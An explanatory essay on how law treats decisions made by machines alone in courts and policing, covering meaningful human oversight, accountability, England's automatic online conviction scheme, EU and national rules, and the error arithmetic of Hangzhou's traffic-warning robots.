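# Machines that judge or police without a human: who answers, what the record proves, and what oversight is needed

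## What does it mean for a machine to decide a case alone?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. Public bodies use it to assess benefit claims, calculate tax and issue penalties. Some of the software applies fixed rules, and some uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Police forces also use machines, and a few of these patrol and warn people with no operator at the controls.

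A machine with the full authority of a judge or a police officer is still mostly hypothetical, but narrower automation already exists. In 2025 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had 55 algorithmic tools for administrative decisions on its register, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. An English statute allows automatic conviction for certain minor offences when the accused pleads guilty online. In most courtrooms, though, software only assists. Robert Buckland, a former British justice minister who has also sat as a part-time judge, wrote in *AI, Judges and Judgement* (about 2023) that most if not all uses of AI in judging were aids to a human judge, such as scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He was giving a practitioner's impression rather than a count, and his paper predates the newest systems.

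In an invented case that goes further, a street machine with a camera records a cyclist riding through a red light. It compares the rider's face with a database and produces a name. A second system charges the woman with that name, a third convicts and fines her, and a fourth takes the money from her bank account. She says the rider was someone else.

In the invented case, engineers built the face matcher, an official chose how close a match had to be, and a clerk may have typed in the addresses. None of that counts as human involvement in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator on automated decisions under the country's general data protection law. Design happens long before any decision about a particular person, so it cannot alter the outcome for that person. The guidance does make one allowance for people who set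 rules in advance. If a shop decides which payment cards it takes and a terminal rejects the rest, the shop made that decision and the terminal only applied it. A rule that whoever crosses on red pays a fine looks like a decision of that kind. But identifying the rider as a particular woman is an evaluation of personal information, and only a machine made it.

### Degrees of human involvement

The usual vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by whether a human must command each use of force (in the loop), can override the robot (on the loop), or has no part in it (out of the loop). Lawyers still use the phrases in roughly that way, as DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, sets out for the American military. For legal decisions four terms are useful:

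- *Decision support* is machine output, such as a score or a draft, that a human is supposed to weigh before deciding.
- *Human in the loop* means that the decision takes effect only after a human approves it.
- *Human on the loop* means that the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can intervene.
- A *solely automated decision* is a decision about a person in which no human weighs the individual case before it takes effect.

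These four terms can overlap because they describe different things. The loop terms describe a person's place in the process, "decision support" describes the output's intended use, and "solely automated" describes what happened in one case. Imagine an officer who has to approve every charge the cyclist's prosecution system proposes, at a rate of 200 an hour, or 18 seconds each. He is in the loop, but if he just clicks "approve" without reviewing the charges, each one is also a solely automated decision.

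Likewise, when a supervisor watches a wall of screens and steps in once in a thousand cases, she has weighed only that case, and the machine has decided the other 999 alone. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) drew the same conclusion about weapons. It also used "fully autonomous" for systems that technically have a human on the loop but whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

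### Why a signature does not settle it

A signature on a decision shows that someone handled it, or at least that it was issued in someone's name, but it is poor evidence that the person considered the case.

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's algorithms had decided cases alone. A group of drivers had challenged decisions by the algorithms, including fines and dismissals, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed them. The court of first instance accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the reviews to be not much more than "a purely symbolic act" and held that the decisions were solely automated, as the London barristers at Fountain Court Chambers report. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) dates the appeal ruling to April 2023. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, organisations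 already could not escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", as quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the Spanish authority, AEPD.

British law now depends on the same point. Under the part of the *Data Protection Act 2018* that covers law enforcement, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That wording has applied in full since 5 February 2026, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put the same test into the general data protection law. In its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) takes "meaningful" to require a reviewer who looks at the decision before anyone applies it, has the authority and discretion to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes account of the data behind the result. The reviewer must do this for every decision, since spot checks would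 let some go out unchecked. The ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May 2026, so the details may still change.

Section 50D of the Act also lets the Secretary of State declare by regulation, subject to a vote in Parliament, that a given kind of arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so the test is not purely factual. A minister could in principle classify a process as having meaningful human involvement even if nobody weighs the case.

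A tool meant to support human decisions can end up making them, even when nobody set out to fake human involvement. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. But they frequently followed the score, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The paper relies on observers' accounts and doesn't count how often officers departed from the score, so the example illustrates the risk but doesn't establish its extent. The EDPS still sensibly recommends that an organisation presume the system is deciding where staff rely heavily on its suggestions.

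Evidence of what the reviewer did would settle whether the machine decided alone. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool and not a legal test, lists some of this evidence: a record of every override, a maximum workload per shift, a written power to override, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. An override rate close to zero is hard to interpret, because it could result from a nearly faultless machine or from a reviewer who reads nothing. To tell these apart, the checklist includes adding deliberate anomalies to the cases and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

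A judge's signature on an opinion identifies who must answer for it, even if litigants can't tell how much of the text the judge weighed. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew opinions after litigants pointed out errors. A law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate had used an AI tool to synthesise information on the case, and the court published an early draft that had never gone through the usual review, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*. Judge Julien Neals explained in a letter that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without authorisation and that his chambers had released the decision through human error. Senator Charles Grassley dismissed the explanations about staff and said of the judges that "the buck stops with them", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley calls on the federal judiciary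 to formally regulate AI use*.

### Accountability, blame and liability

Having to answer for a decision is thus different from having weighed it. The standard analysis of accountability, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is about the European Union, not machines. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who is a person or an organisation, and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

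Every part of this is necessary, including the consequences. Bovens insists on them because an actor who cannot face consequences is merely handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Bad publicity can also be a consequence. The later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps the same sequence, dividing the relationship into giving reasons, debate, and consequences that may be good or bad for the actor.

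The definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for well-behaved officials, from accountability as a mechanism. Only the mechanism gives the cyclist someone to question. Transparency is not enough, because the police could send her the complete log of the face match without anyone being obliged to justify it. Control is also different, because it can operate in advance and without any explanation, whereas accountability looks back. An engineer who can switch the street machine off has control over it, even if he never has to explain why he left it on.

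Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, raises the question of whether a human's mere presence in or on the loop implies accountability. Under Bovens's definition, it does not, because a person is accountable only if some forum can question them about what they did and they may face consequences.

The machine cannot take his place either, at least for now. A language model can answer a court's question, but Bovens's actor is under an obligation and has something to lose, and it is hard to see how a fine or a ruined reputation could affect a face matcher. The actor has to be a person or an organisation behind the machine, and there may be many of them: the manufacturer, the police force, the prosecution service, the court administration. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it: hold the organisation to account as a single body,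 summon the official at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by his own contribution. He considers the last the fairest to individuals, but it requires the forum to find out who did what.

Moral blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves reproach, and it usually depends on what the person knew and could control. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. Either can exist without the other, and accountability can exist without both. Suppose the face match was wrong. The state might have to compensate the cyclist even though every employee had acted sensibly and no one was to blame. An engineer who knew that the matcher failed in the dark and kept quiet would deserve blame, even if the cyclist had no legal claim against him. A chief constable might have to explain the error to a parliamentary committee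 even though he was neither at fault nor liable. Some philosophers argue that harm caused by a machine can leave a responsibility gap, in which no one meets the conditions for blame. Even if they are right, someone may still have to explain the harm or be liable for it.

### Five stages, and whom the cyclist could have questioned

Public law developed to hold human officials accountable, not automated systems, according to the summary in SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, and Britain has no specific legal framework for the state's use of automated decisions. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on the subject. The cyclist's case shows in detail where in the process human officials used to be involved.

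*Detect.* A police officer at the junction would have watched the rider cross, stopped her and asked who she was. The stop matters because the officer would have had the actual rider in front of him, while the street machine has only an image and a match. The rider could have questioned the officer on the spot, and the woman in the dock could have questioned him in court about the distance, the light and how sure he was. Detection also matters in law because criminal procedure traditionally starts from a suspicion, which permits intrusive measures and in turn gives the suspect her defence rights. Sabine Gless, in *Introduction to Human–Robot Interaction and Procedural Issues in Criminal Justice*, points out that data analysis can now produce suspicions about matters that would otherwise never have come to the authorities' attention.

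*Accuse.* A prosecutor, or in a small case a police supervisor, would have read the officer's report and considered whether the evidence was good enough and the case worth bringing. The cyclist could have sent that person proof that she was at work that evening and asked why the case was going ahead.

A magistrate would have heard the officer and the cyclist and decided whom to believe. The cyclist could have questioned the officer in front of the magistrate and asked for the reasons for the verdict, though she could not have cross-examined the magistrate himself.

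*Enforce.* A fines officer or bailiff would have collected the money, and she could have asked him who had ordered it. Enforcement is the least judicial of the five jobs, but a person at the door can also notice that he has the wrong address, or wait a week when someone tells him that the case is in dispute.

*Review.* An appeal judge would have reviewed the case using the officer's notes and the magistrate's reasons, and the cyclist could have asked for the officer to testify again. In the automated version, the reviewer may be the first human to look at her case, and finds an image, a match score and some logs. Gless warns that judges and defendants alike will struggle to find out how such data were produced, since the systems may be unable to explain their reasoning and may be protected by trade secrets. Even a careful review doesn't make the original decision a human one, because the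 conviction took effect before anyone had considered it.

The stages also depend on each other. Only the detection stage names this woman as the rider. If the systems at the four later stages take the name as given, they add no check on the one fact she disputes. Officials who don't check can pass an error along in the same way, but she can at least raise her objection with each of them.

Her complaint therefore raises three questions. The first is which person or organisation must explain the false match to a forum that can act on it, and who pays. The second is what the record can prove, given that she was elsewhere and only a machine identified her. The third is what oversight such a system requires, and whether a human reviewer would have noticed that it had the wrong woman.

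## Where does the law let a machine decide a case, and where does one do so?

English law allows a person to be convicted of a crime without a magistrate taking part. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* added this procedure to the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* as sections 16G to 16M, which came into force on 7 November 2023. It is the closest England comes to having a machine convict people. Probably no one has been convicted this way, because the government has not yet listed the offences it covers.

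### Conviction by accepting an offer

A prosecutor starts the procedure by serving a written charge and other papers on the accused. If the automatic option is available, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment No. 2) Rules 2023* require the papers to include a notice explaining it. The accused can turn the option down and have a magistrate deal with the case. She accepts it by sending an electronic message in which she pleads guilty and agrees to the conviction and the penalty. Under section 16H the conviction then follows "by virtue of accepting" the offer, and nobody at the court reads the file first.

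The government's draft *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* regulations set most of the penalty in a table. The fine would be £66 for failing to produce a valid train ticket, £80 for the equivalent offence in Tyne and Wear and on three tram networks, and £123 for fishing with a rod but no licence. A 40% surcharge would bring the train passenger's total to £92.40 before compensation and costs. The prosecutor sets those two amounts, and no judge reviews them beforehand. The draft caps compensation at £10, but section 16I does not cap costs.

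The offender then receives a notice of the penalties and must pay within 28 days of the conviction. The notice also names a magistrates' court, and the law treats the conviction as that court's own. This gives her a court to go to if something is wrong, but no magistrate there could give reasons for the conviction, because none of them considered it.

Parliament limited the scheme to adults and organisations accused of summary offences (the least serious kind, which magistrates try without a jury) that do not carry imprisonment. A minister must list each offence in regulations, and both Houses must approve the list.

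The accused's own plea also settles what is usually the only disputed fact in such a case, whether she had a ticket. The software only has to register that she accepted and look up the fine, which is closer to the payment terminal in the ICO's draft guidance than to a judge weighing evidence. The conviction is still a solely automated decision, and the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft regulations calls the procedure "an entirely automated process". But the procedure could not be used to convict the cyclist in the invented case on a face match, because she denies that she was the rider and a magistrate would have to hear her.

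A human can intervene afterwards, because section 16M lets a magistrates' court set the conviction aside if it appears unjust. A magistrate sitting alone can do this, but one who is inclined to refuse must pass the case to a larger bench, and both sides must have the chance to attend and argue. The court can also set aside a penalty whose amount is unjust and impose any sentence it could have passed on an early guilty plea. The offender or the prosecutor can apply, or the court can act on its own initiative, and the section sets no deadline.

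### What the critics feared

Two campaign groups opposed the scheme while it was going through Parliament: JUSTICE, a law reform and human rights organisation, and Fair Trials, which works internationally on defendants' rights. Their objections overlapped, and some hold up better than others against the text that Parliament passed.

The most damaging objection concerns false guilty pleas. Fair Trials' *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2021) points out that innocent people plead guilty to avoid the time and cost of a trial. At the time, the median case took more than 160 days from the report of the offence to its completion. Someone who cannot take a day off work or pay a lawyer has good reason to click "accept". In an ordinary case, a magistrate might notice that the plea makes no sense. Here the conviction rests entirely on the plea, so nothing else in the procedure will correct a false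 one.

The European Court of Human Rights has held that a person who gives up a trial must do so voluntarily and with full awareness of the facts and the legal consequences. Fair Trials doubted that a website could establish this. The government answered with guidance on each screen, telephone help, and a cooling-off period in which defendants could withdraw their agreement. These measures would help people who are confused, but would do little for someone who understands that she is innocent and that contesting the case would cost her more than the fine.

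JUSTICE's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2022) objected that the form offers a choice between guilty and not guilty, with no room for mitigating circumstances. The ministry replied that the option is voluntary, and anyone with something to say in mitigation can go to a magistrate. But a person who doesn't know that her circumstances matter has no reason to choose the slower route. Kent Law Society had raised the example of rail passengers who could not afford a ticket, whom the system would treat like those who chose not to buy one. According to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, the ministry replied that the scheme would catch only strict liability offences, which need no proof of intent, and not deliberate evasion of payment. That explains why the software need not check for dishonesty, but not why poor and rich passengers should pay the same £66, when a magistrate who sets a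 fine has to take account of the offender's means.

Software errors are a more concrete worry. JUSTICE cited a fault in the English courts' computer systems, reported in 2021, that had entered incorrect guilty pleas for more than 5,000 defendants. In a procedure where accepting the offer is itself the conviction, the same fault would convict people directly. Section 16G adds to the risk by treating a message that purports to come from the accused as if she had sent it. If the invented cyclist's flatmate accepted an offer in her name, the cyclist would be guilty in law until a court set the conviction aside. JUSTICE's briefing set out an amendment requiring the court to establish that the message came from the accused if she promptly denied sending it, but the Act as passed contains no such rule.

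Two of the objections are weaker. JUSTICE noted that an estimated 71% of people do not respond to letters under the single justice procedure, in which one magistrate decides minor cases on paper. That is a serious defect in the paper procedure, but silence cannot lead to an automatic online conviction, because the accused has to accept it. Fair Trials complained that an offender gets a hearing on setting aside a conviction only in limited circumstances, but these include when a single magistrate wants to refuse her application, which is when she most needs a hearing.

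Both groups also expected the list of offences to grow, with some justification. The ministry planned a review within two years "with a view to expanding the number of offences". The statutory limits would allow it to add Fair Trials' examples of selling alcohol to children and racist chanting at football matches. Riding a bicycle through a red light is also a summary offence that does not carry a prison sentence. There was little evidence to support expansion. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2021), an MP cited the charity Transform Justice, which had found no public data on an online conviction system introduced in 2015 for motoring offences, not even on how many people pleaded guilty.

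### Why nobody appears to have used it

On 4 December 2023, the government laid before Parliament the draft regulations that would have opened the scheme to the ticket and fishing offences. UK Parliament's page of the same name (2023) shows that the government withdrew the draft from both Houses on 23 January 2024, with the entry "Instrument cannot become law". Withdrawal ends the procedure, as UK Parliament's *Instrument withdrawn from the House of Lords* explains, so the government would have to start again with a new draft. The record does not include the government's reasons for withdrawing it.

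More than two years later, the barrister Alex McHugh wrote in *Single Justice Procedure and Automatic Online Conviction and Penalty*, a practice note updated in May 2026, that the instrument listing the offences "has not yet been made". His note also says that defendants have been able to choose automatic conviction since November 2023, which is easy to misread. The sections have been law since then, but no prosecutor can lawfully make the offer until an offence is listed. This implies that nobody should have a conviction of this kind, though the courts have published no figure to confirm it.

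Minor cases in England therefore still go to a human, often a magistrate using the single justice procedure. A minister described the procedure in Parallel Parliament's *Prosecutions* (2025) as an important route for minor offences where the defendant has pleaded guilty or not responded. In 2024, however, two train companies admitted using it to prosecute a type of fare evasion that it could not legally cover, and Irish Legal News' *England* (2024) reported that about 75,000 convictions would have to be set aside. The mistake shows that a human deciding cases on paper can give little protection when the volume is high, although it doesn't show that software would have done better.

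### European data protection law and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

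The GDPR does not apply when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process data to deal with crime. Instead, Article 11 of the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because a suspect can hardly refuse freely. A member state can authorise such decisions by law, but the law must provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Decisions based on biometric data, such as a face match, also require suitable measures to protect the person's rights and interests.

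So a European parliament could in principle authorise an automated fine. It would have to give the cyclist a way to reach a human, but Article 11 does not explicitly require the human to look at her case before the fine takes effect.

Both rules depend on what counts as a decision, so an organisation could try to escape them by having one company's software produce a score and another company's employee act on it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she wanted SCHUFA to tell her about the data behind it.

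SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court disagreed (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scores were automatic or that refusing credit was significant enough, so the only question was whether a score was a decision. The German judges had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so the court held that the score itself was the decision.

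The test, as quoted by National Law Review, is whether the third party "draws strongly" on the score. The judgment did not ban credit scoring. The court sent the case back to Wiesbaden so German judges could decide whether national law provided a valid exception, according to Michalsons, a South African law firm.

The court had a practical reason for looking at the score. The bank usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it and so can't explain it, and if SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have had no duty to do so. The woman would have had no organisation both able and obliged to give her an explanation. This was another case of the problem of many hands, and the court solved it by placing the duties on SCHUFA, which had the information.

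On the court's reasoning, the face match in the cyclist's case looks like the real decision, since every later step relied on it, even if an officer pressed a button at the end. This is only an analogy, because the judgment interpreted the GDPR, not the directive on law enforcement, and its wording concerns third parties that make or end contracts. A bank that follows the score in nearly every case draws on it strongly, but the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

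### The AI Act and the courts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by how dangerous they are, roughly as other EU laws regulate products. Point 8(a) of its Annex III (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) lists as high-risk those AI systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. High-risk systems may go on the market, but their makers and users have extra duties, including keeping logs and arranging human oversight.

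The Act does not classify every program used in a courthouse as high-risk. *Recital 61* (2024), part of its explanatory preamble, excludes purely ancillary work such as anonymising judgments or passing messages between staff. Article 6(3) also exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. Under the text as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, a system may qualify for this exemption if it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished.

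The exemption gives developers a reason to split a powerful tool into parts that look harmless. An example from the European Commission's help desk for the Act guards against this. It describes one system that does preparatory work on a case, searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of reasoning, and then suggests passages for the final decision. The Commission considers the whole system high-risk because its combined output may influence the result. A separate system that did only the preparatory work could qualify for the exemption.

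No article of the Act expressly prohibits replacing a judge with a machine, and the practice is not on the Act's list of prohibited practices. The recital says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but recitals explain a law and help courts to interpret it; they do not create binding rules by themselves. Point 8(a) refers to systems that assist a judicial authority, which implies that there is someone to assist. The recital and the constitutional rights to a fair hearing would both count heavily against a government that tried to install a machine as judge.

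The Act settles even less for public administration. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* lists questions that the Act does not directly address, including what legal basis an authority needs for automated decisions, whether software may exercise discretion, and how a human should review the result before a case reaches court. National law has to settle these questions.

The high-risk duties for courts have not started. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

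### Countries that reserve the decision and countries that release it

In Italy, an ordinary statute reserves judicial decisions for human magistrates. Under Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, only they may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and which judicial measures to adopt. If the law protected only the final ruling, software could establish the facts and leave the judge to draw the obvious conclusion. Judges may still use AI as an aid, and the law alone cannot ensure that they think about its output.

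In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion encouraging courts to use AI widely, for work that includes drafting documents and finding similar cases. The opinion bars AI from making judicial decisions in place of a judge, however far the technology develops, and keeps responsibility with the person who decides. It directs courts to treat AI output only as reference material and gives judges the right to stop using the tools. Because the opinion is the court system's own policy, it is good evidence of what Chinese courts are supposed to do, but weaker evidence of how a judge with a heavy caseload uses an AI draft.

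In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy in July 2025 that forbids judges in the state's district courts to use AI tools to reach findings or judgments. UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, also treat AI as support for human judges, but they are not binding.

The rules that permit automation mostly concern officials, whose decisions a court can review. Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act, such as a permit or a refusal, entirely by automatic means. Another law must allow this for that type of case, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The second condition limits automation to questions with one correct answer under the rules. Software can decide a claim if a statute grants a benefit to everyone below a certain income, but not if the statute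 says that an official "may" grant it in cases of hardship.

The rule does not prevent factual errors. A machine can correctly apply a fixed fine for crossing on red and still fine the wrong cyclist. Section 24 of the same German Act partly addresses this by requiring authorities that use automatic systems to consider facts that a person supplies and that the automatic process would have missed. German tax law applies the same idea. Tax offices may assess returns fully automatically, but if a taxpayer writes something in the form's free-text field, an official must review the return.

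Britain's general data protection law used to contain the same prohibition as the GDPR, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* reversed this for most decisions. An organisation may now take a significant decision by machine alone if it tells the person about it and enables her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for sensitive information, which includes biometric data used to identify someone.

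The police have similar but separate rules. An English force that wanted to build the invented system could not rely on the general permission, because the decision would rest on a face match. It would need either the cyclist's explicit consent, which she would be unlikely to give, or a law that required or authorised the decision. The rules are less strict for less sensitive data. The police can leave out the safeguards where this is necessary for purposes such as not obstructing an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person affected may not know until afterwards that a machine has made a decision about her.

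Germany limits the kinds of decision a machine may make, whereas Britain focuses on what people can do about a decision once it is made. The British approach allows machines to make far more decisions, including ones that call for judgement, so it depends much more on people using their right to object and on a human then reviewing their case properly.

### When a machine's letter is not a decision

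All of these rules are based on the assumption that a machine can make a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian federal appeal court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision.

Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. After he discussed payment with the tax office, it sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by a certain date. The letter said this included interest. He paid the lump sum. The tax office then told him he still owed more than A$300,000 because it had never decided to waive the interest. An officer had entered details into a computer system, which produced the letter from a template, and the officer had not checked the text before it went out.

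Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision needs a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no officer had concluded that Mr Pintarich should be free of the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how governments now work, and he worried that an agency could disown whatever its computers sent out.

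The facts were somewhat unusual, because a human official was dealing with the case and the software misstated his position. But the reasoning also applies to a system that assesses a claim and grants or refuses it. If a decision requires a mind, a fully automated system never makes one. That could help a citizen show that a demand for money has no legal basis. It harms a citizen who has relied on a favourable letter, and it could leave a person with nothing to challenge if the procedure covers only "decisions".

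Legislators can avoid the difficulty by attributing the computer's output to somebody. Australia's migration and social security laws let officials arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treat the results as decisions of the minister or the department's head. English law likewise treats an automatic conviction as the conviction of a named magistrates' court. Attribution gives the citizen an office to sue or appeal against, but it cannot supply the reasoning that the majority in *Pintarich* looked for. In the SCHUFA case, the European court reached almost the opposite result from *Pintarich*. It treated a computer's score as a decision, even though a bank issued the refusal, because it asked what had determined the outcome for the woman rather than what anyone had been thinking.

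### The robot judges that weren't

In February 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that it had a project to build a robot judge, or even an ambition to have one. It said that Estonia was looking at automating procedural steps in its courts. The American magazine *Wired* had reported in 2019 that the ministry wanted an AI system to decide small claims of up to €7,000, and the story spread worldwide. Estonia is still the usual example of a country with a robot judge, but a claim about automated courts that traces back to the 2019 story is not evidence of practice.

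As of October 2026, no court appears to have officially confirmed that it issues rulings in contested cases without a human. The systems that come closest produce drafts. In a Los Angeles pilot, software drafts tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that Californian judges often publish before a hearing so that the lawyers know what to argue about. This is decision support, and the parties can challenge the draft's reasoning at the hearing before the ruling becomes final. Whether they succeed may depend on how attached the judge has become to the draft.

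Private arbitration has moved faster. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers disputes that parties have agreed to keep out of court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. This gives the machine much more of the work than legal research does, because it proposes who should win.

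Courts let machines act alone when nobody disputes the claim. German civil procedure allows courts to process applications for payment orders by machine. A creditor states how much she is owed, and the court issues the order without examining whether the debt exists. The court must note this in the order. The debtor has two weeks to object. If he objects, the claim can proceed as an ordinary lawsuit before a judge. Otherwise, the creditor can obtain an order enforceable against his property.

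## What may a police machine do without an officer?

The traffic robots in Hangzhou, a city in eastern China, have less legal power than the German software that issues payment orders. They can tell a rider to put on a helmet, but they cannot fine or arrest her. Hangzhou put 15 of them on duty on 1 May 2026. Each is 1.88 metres tall, moves on wheels, and wears a black police cap and a reflective vest.

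China's traffic robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between set positions without remote control, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. They use cameras and radar to detect riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal. When a robot detects a violation, it gives the person a spoken warning. Traffic police can monitor and dispatch the robots from a central platform, so a human is on the loop, but nobody approves a warning before the robot gives it.

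According to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), if someone ignores three reminders, the system stores the evidence and sends it to a warning centre run by the traffic police. A human there decides what to do. Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, notes that this arrangement fits Chinese policing law, which gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. The arrangement also means that a mistaken warning does little more than embarrass a rider, unless the officer at the centre repeats the mistake.

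SUPCON Information, which makes the robots, says they have issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped cut monthly helmetless-riding and stop-line violations by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify these figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not answer its questions. The number of warnings is also hard to reconcile with a late-June report in People's Daily, which put the total at just over 25,000 after eight weeks. The robots would have had to issue about 145,000 in the next eight. They may have worked longer hours, or the two counts may measure different things.

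Knightscope, an American company that also makes police robots, claimed that its patrol robots in Huntington Park, California, had reduced crime reports by 46% and increased arrests by 27%. But according to *Regulating Police Robots*, a paper on American law and policy by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, the city's police chief admitted that there were few examples of arrests made because of the robot, though it had been useful for investigating vandalism against it.

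### Why 95% accuracy does not justify a stop

SUPCON also says that its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. If this means that 95% of the warnings were correct, about 8,500 of the 170,000 were wrong. But "accuracy" often means the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, including the people it rightly ignores, and then far more of the warnings could have been wrong.

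If 1,000,000 people pass a robot and 2% of them break a rule, there are 20,000 offenders and 980,000 innocent people. A robot that flags 95% of the offenders and, by mistake, 5% of the innocent will flag 19,000 offenders and 49,000 innocent people. It classifies 95% of the passers-by correctly, compared with 98% for a robot that never flags anyone, but only 28% of its flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common the offence is (the base rate). In the table, the robot stays the same and only the share of people who offend changes.

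| Share who offend | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 1,900 | 49,900 | 4% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 40,000 | 83% |

These error rates are assumptions, and the Hangzhou robots may do much better. For 95% of the flags to be correct when 2% of people offend, the robot must wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 1,000. A buyer would need to ask for the robot's actual rate of wrongful flags, measured on the streets where it will work, in both rain and sun.

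Repeating the reminder three times might help if the errors come from something brief, such as a passing shadow. It could also raise the share of mistakes among the remaining cases. Suppose nine out of ten real offenders put their helmets on when the robot tells them to, leaving only 1,900 of the 19,000. Riders already wearing helmets that the camera cannot see have nothing to correct, so if the camera keeps making the same mistake, all 49,000 wrong flags could remain. The officers at the warning centre would then receive about 26 mistaken files for every correct one.

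Human officers also make mistakes, and the same arithmetic applies to them. But an officer cannot examine a million people, and she can look at the rider's head before acting. A machine that acted on every flag would stop or fine 49,000 innocent people.

### Who holds the suspicion?

In the United States, an officer may briefly detain someone on "reasonable suspicion" of a crime. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court required the officer to be able to point to specific facts that justify the stop. The courts have avoided putting a percentage on this standard, so a 28% chance is not obviously too low. But the percentage describes everyone the machine flags, and gives the officer no fact about the woman in front of him, such as that her head is bare.

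The officer who makes a stop does not have to be the person who formed the suspicion. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed police to stop a man based on another department's wanted flyer, as long as that department had facts to support its suspicion. A court can question the officer who issued a flyer, but with a camera system someone would have to reconstruct what it detected and how often it is wrong. The safer course is to treat an alert like an anonymous tip, which an officer has to check before relying on it.

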